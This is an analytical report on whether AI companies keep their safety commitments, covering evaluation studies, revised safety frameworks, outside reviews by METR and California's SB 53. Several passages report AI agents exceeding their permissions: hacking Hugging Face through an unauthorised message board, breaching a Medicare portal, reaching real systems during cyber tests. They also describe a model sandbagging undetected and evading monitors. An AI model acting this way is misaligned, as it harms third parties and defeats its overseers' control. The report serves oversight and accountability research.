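The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where most companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity measures, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two of the three, and only Anthropic described an insider programme. Companies have a reason for secrecy here, but Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably say more without weakening their security, since at least one company published evidence for each measure. They also note that the commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

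Companies also scored low on showing that they had given a trust and safety team the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, did so. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for this low score, because the other companies could publish such evidence without helping attackers.

Some full marks are equally uninformative. Companies did best on the promise to label AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that produce either. Four of the 30 indicators covered this promise, so a company could earn 13% of the total score without making any such models. Apple also scored 13% in total, but it did make such models and earned nothing for labelling their output.

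All 16 companies also earned credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Membership doesn't show that a company shared anything. Only seven earned the separate point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks.

Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

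A company could also score well for work that its own staff considered inadequate, because the researchers left out press reports. OpenAI passed all three indicators on testing its models for dangers. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

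Companies could meet the wording of a commitment and still miss much of its purpose. Transformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the outlet that a scheme with such exclusions arguably still complied.

### What the safety frameworks promise

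At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the more specific promise to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had done so and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Those six are among the few clear cases of a broken promise, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

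The researchers are from SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included whether a framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept and whether it assigns someone to challenge management's decisions. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

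Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A low score means that a company's promises fall short of a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not that it broke its promises. But a framework that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new commitments.

Nine of the 12 frameworks contained no commitment to look for kinds of risk the company hadn't already listed. All 12 scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but the final decision usually rests with senior executives, and seven frameworks made no provision for internal audits.

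Most of the frameworks also had wording about pausing development that was too vague to violate. It is easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise, so simply counting broken promises could make the companies with the best frameworks look the worst.

Eight companies appear in both studies. The first column of scores shows how much public evidence each company had produced on its White House commitments, and the second shows how its framework compared with SaferAI's standard.

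| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The rankings are similar, but companies score higher in both studies for putting things in writing, so the agreement is weak evidence that the leading companies behave better. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third of the 12 companies.

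Stelling and colleagues took every framework at face value. They suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says this is partly because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standardised external audits are lacking.

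### Promises that companies rewrote

Some companies weakened their frameworks after publishing them. In February 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, released a draft framework that set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), although it had committed in the draft to sharing its test results. In August, it published the final framework without the thresholds or the commitment to outside testing, and with "would" changed to "may" in several places.

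According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft in hacking tests. They found no clear justification for dropping those thresholds, so outsiders can't rule out that xAI did so because Grok 4 had crossed them. xAI could argue that a draft doesn't bind anyone, or that the thresholds were badly chosen.

Google DeepMind also removed details from its framework without a clear explanation. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the pace seen from 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could have tried to measure a doubling, but Google DeepMind can now decide for itself what counts as substantial. The new version also allows the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models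 already pose.

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, committed the company to a dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk, because it thought its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed no longer contained this commitment, and they don't mention OpenAI giving a reason for dropping it. OpenAI may still do the work internally. OpenAI replaced that framework in May 2026, and the dispute over risk tiers missing from its system cards concerns the new one.

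### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The best-documented change is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

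Anthropic says it followed the policy when it first became demanding. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards for some models, including software that blocks requests and answers that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it applied the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer promises a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is to protect model weights well enough to stop theft by foreign governments. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety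 goals that it describes as nonbinding.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high either. Governments had also been slow to act, and Anthropic thought no company could meet the hardest requirements alone. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

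According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. American managers with weak financial controls faced a similar temptation.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed that it had broken its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic probably hadn't broken the version in force at the time, because it says it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels. A footnote in the old policy also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and failed to correct that impression.

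The timing is a more serious problem than the wording. A promise to stop in an emergency is useful only if it is still in force when the emergency comes, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming more dangerous. Meanwhile, a company can benefit from its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei sees this as a way of pressing competitors to improve, and it may be, but an advantage in hiring is also the kind of reward that, in Meyer and Rowan's theory, leads organisations to adopt policies they don't carry out.

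Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

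Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April and was at least the sixth version since 2023. It includes a log of changes to earlier versions. The log and the published reasons for the changes give outsiders a much better chance of judging the revisions than they had with xAI or Google DeepMind.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety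 and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training earlier in the year after things went wrong. In August, Kahn (2026) reported a two-week pause at OpenAI following a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

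These decisions are better evidence of a company's priorities than a policy is, because they take up staff time and delay products. They also fit what Anthropic had promised. Its published goals included much stronger security, and the November delay is close to what its abandoned promise to pause would have required. But Anthropic was no longer bound by that promise, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do.

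It is difficult to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% after the announcement. One day's share price can't show how much the delay hurt the company, and investors may reward such an announcement before anyone knows what comes of it, as Westphal and Zajac found with executive pay plans.

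Outside forecasters expect the six-week delay to do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days from a mathematical model, but thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, is a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei proposes.

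Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that continuing this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. It explains that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sources rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates don't independently confirm each other.

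The forecasts don't show whether the six-week delay achieved its purpose. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve security and alignment before training the next model, which it could do without slowing AI progress. A better test would be what the company had changed by January and whether the model weights were harder to steal. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, which leaves the company to judge its own work.

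Critics object that these steps are too small and that the company is free to choose them. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. If a company pauses only when it chooses to, nobody can show that it failed to pause when it should have.

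The 14-day wait is easier to check. An examiner would need the date Anthropic finished training each model and records of which models its researchers used over the next two weeks. The findings could still be disputed, mainly because the promise covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which ones do.

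## What do outsiders find when AI developers let them in?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outsiders read internal documents, question staff and examine some of the systems behind their published promises. Most of them came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports that year, it agreed that the risk was low but found flaws in Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

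### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. One section is about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

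Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims, most of them about the models' abilities, their inclinations and the company's safeguards. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. It is less sure of its safeguards, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way.

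Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. In auditors' terms, they inspected a document but did not re-perform any of the company's checks, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

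Their best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This distinction matters because the models are improving quickly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that an able model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is then

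0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1%

If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low rating that depends on weak models may not last. To keep the same rating for a more capable model, the company would need better safeguards or better evidence that the model is aligned.

The internal report also changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring of what its models do inside the company. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of a monitor's weaknesses could help someone evade it. But as with selective disclosure, anyone who read only the public version had reason to trust the monitoring more than METR did.

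Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

### How fast Anthropic said its research was going

Anthropic's risk reports also cover the danger that AI will automate research and development, including building better AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company had written about this in its first report, from February. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

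METR wrote that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low". It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also prepared a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so outside scrutiny seems to have influenced what the company told the public.

The August report allows a more direct comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements, both described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied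 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was not false, because it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. That uncertainty may have affected whether Anthropic should have treated its early warning threshold as crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

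METR also made its own estimate, with far more access than it had for the misalignment review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

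Readers can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions protect the company's commercial interests, but they are also reasonable on safety grounds if rapid AI progress is dangerous.

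### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. The testers found gaps in the system's coverage, including its coverage of training runs.

OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the testers it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards then in use. The testers have not checked this.

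The testers examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July and left out changes already in progress, so their July findings don't show whether the new system works. OpenAI's account of the repairs is therefore another self-report, although an unusually specific one. An examiner could check it by comparing a list of training runs with the monitoring records and looking for runs that nobody monitored.

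### The terms on which outsiders get in

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun doing this with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto what they publish.

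OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
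| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor, independently |
| The company's power over the report | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto it | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the terms in the table are the best it offers.

An evaluator's right to publish is less useful when the evidence is confidential. Anthropic had a full veto over METR's misalignment review, a short judgement of a written argument, and removed nothing. The later assessment of research speed drew on confidential research data, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Deeper access gives an evaluator a better basis for its conclusions, but also more material that the company will want to keep confidential.

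METR can at least tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of an ordinary company report would not know what was missing.

The evaluators' independence is harder to settle. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It depends on AI developers for that access, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for their fees.

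Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

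These objections are reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they are weaker reasons to doubt its published findings, several of which embarrassed the companies that gave it access. METR's staff also have some expertise that an accountant without personal ties to the industry would probably lack.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks evaluators should earn trust by investigating open questions and publishing as much of what they find as possible. Readers could then tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one, and other developers could copy safety measures that work.

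As an example, Cotra cites an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first data proved too limited. OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR did not publish the prompts or code it used, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but could not easily repeat its analysis.

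### Incidents as unplanned tests

Evaluators agree with a company in advance on when they will visit and what they may examine, but an incident can test a control without that agreement.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests depended on one such control. In these tests, a model tries to break into a simulated network with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the testers need to keep it away from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

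Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records to share with METR for an outside review. That incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic published its account on 9 September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of the search. If it caught only 70% of such incidents, the chance that it would find all four is

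0.7^4 ≈ 24%

Anthropic was also relying on its own model to review the conduct of its models.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later backed away from that account, and Amodei agreed that the matter could have been handled better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

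A separate incident supports the later explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately turned on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Because the access was intentional, a misconfiguration can't explain what the model did. The institute published its report on 4 August, within about a month of the test.

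In June, a month after OpenAI published its framework covering loss of control, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

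The breach shows that OpenAI failed to keep one of its agents out of a government system, and that the government heard about it roughly three months late. But the breach was minor, far short of the disasters that the framework covers, so it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke a promise.

Such delays combine the time a company takes to notice a problem with the time it takes to tell anyone. Noticing took much longer than telling in Anthropic's January incident, and again with a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company disclosed this eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, and revised its past rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For most of a year, Anthropic could have sincerely given a pollster a wrong answer about this safeguard.

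These incidents can't show how often the controls fail, because the public hears only about failures that somebody found and disclosed. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results may look worse than one that never searches.

### Who agrees to be examined

Only a few companies have accepted this kind of scrutiny. Four took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including a record of their reasoning, and told METR how the company used and monitored AI. Each also approved which private information METR could disclose. Companies that agree to such scrutiny may be more careful than those that refuse, in which case the findings make the industry as a whole look better than it is. But some may refuse mainly to protect trade secrets.

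The task itself pushes the findings in the other direction. The testers at OpenAI were looking for weaknesses, and skilled people with access to the code will find some in almost any complex system. A list of flaws doesn't show how well the monitoring usually works. This objection applies less to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because METR was judging a conclusion and could agree with it, as it did.

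The visits were also short. Six days or three weeks may be enough to find a fault, but not to establish that controls work consistently over time. The embedded evaluators could test this if they stay for a year and choose the weeks and models to examine themselves. METR took part in nearly all of the earlier work, so any weakness in its methods could affect several findings. OpenAI's use of four assessors should reduce that risk.

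Companies can also narrow an examination after it has begun. METR had planned to check whether Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer in line with its stated priorities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

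## Does a legal duty to keep the promise close the gap?

METR never finished its check of Anthropic's computing power because Anthropic had agreed to the check voluntarily and could narrow its scope. Lawmakers can take that choice away by requiring a company to follow its own policy and letting a public official demand its records and seek fines for violations. Two such laws have been in force long enough to produce disputes and some evidence. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, and New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants.

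### How SB 53 works

SB 53 binds each large frontier developer to the safety framework it publishes. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the state doesn't dictate the approach. No official approves the framework before it takes effect.

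The law is about catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It gives outsiders and officials several things to check:

- The summaries that a company publishes with each new model have to include the results of its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
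- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential.
- It has to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
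- Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

The statute doesn't set up routine inspections, so the state relies on documents the companies write and on employees who come forward. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog group can complain, but it can't sue under the act. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, also bind smaller frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

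Earlier drafts of California's bill were tougher. A California Legislature analysis of the late amendments shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

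The narrower definition of an incident soon mattered. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. Judging by the statute's wording, the attack probably fell outside the law because a developer's loss of control over a model is reportable only if someone is killed or injured, and agents can break into a company's servers without hurting anyone. A model's deception of its own developer can also count as an incident, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

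In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request suggests that a company's position on regulation can change quickly after a public failure, but it can't show how OpenAI would behave under a stricter law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high" under its safety framework at the time, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work,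 and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

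OpenAI may have intended that meaning all along. But it explained the rule in the same report where it said it had followed it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was clarifying the rule or changing it. Under SB 53, a company has to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but not an explanation of what the text already meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before releasing the model.

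Suppose the bank's policy requires a review of "high-risk systems that affect customers", and the lending department releases an internal fraud model without one. Nobody could reasonably complain if the bank had explained in January that the rule excluded internal systems. But if it first said so in the model's release note, a sceptic would suspect it of interpreting the rule to suit the launch. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation of OpenAI, so the first test of the law ended without a public ruling.

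### The missing risk tiers

Nolan and Forlini report that The Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking the law at least three times that year by leaving the risk tiers out of its system cards. The complaint covers a preview of GPT-5.6 released in June, the full model released in July and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI had defined the tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, before it released any of the three. The Midas Project was especially concerned about loss of control because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

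OpenAI says it complied with SB 53. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two frameworks similarly in May, when it announced that the new framework would apply the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

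This answer is incomplete, because OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that this is its framework for the purposes of Californian law. OpenAI can't meet a promise in one document just by keeping a promise in another. But it also wrote that the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might well look at both.

OpenAI defined tiers for only three of its four categories, and promised to use them only where practicable. Fortune made the promise sound firmer by reporting that OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three in all four. The table shows the framework alongside the ratings OpenAI gave a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

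| Risk category | Tiers in the May framework | Closest rating under the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High, for biological and chemical capabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | No matching category |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | High for AI self-improvement, which is only part of the category |

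For cyber offence, OpenAI's defence is fairly good. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The May framework's description of tier three is almost the same, so a reader can work out the tier and adding the number would reveal little.

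Loss of control is different because OpenAI gives a good deal of evidence about Astra but doesn't assign it a tier. OpenAI describes a tier-two model as one that can reliably evade detection, including by software that monitors its written reasoning. In the Astra system card, it reports that the model can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. It also reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor. The reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI thinks "sometimes" amounts to "reliably".

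The two frameworks also set different thresholds for severe harm. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, like SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model might therefore pose a risk that matters under the law but doesn't meet the older framework's definition. However, OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and the two frameworks describe cyber capability in nearly identical terms, which suggests that the difference may not matter much for cyber risks.

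Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what its staff did internally. SB 53 doesn't require companies to use tiers, but a company that puts them in its framework has to use them as it said it would and publish a summary of the results of the assessments it carried out. OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it didn't explicitly promise to publish a tier.

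If OpenAI assigned tiers but left them out of its summary, the dispute is about whether a summary can omit the overall grade. If it assigned none, it would need to explain why assigning them wasn't practicable even for cyber offence, where it wrote that it uses measurable thresholds to make decisions. It would also need to explain its statement that it reviews the tiers for every category, which can't be literally true because harmful manipulation has no tiers.

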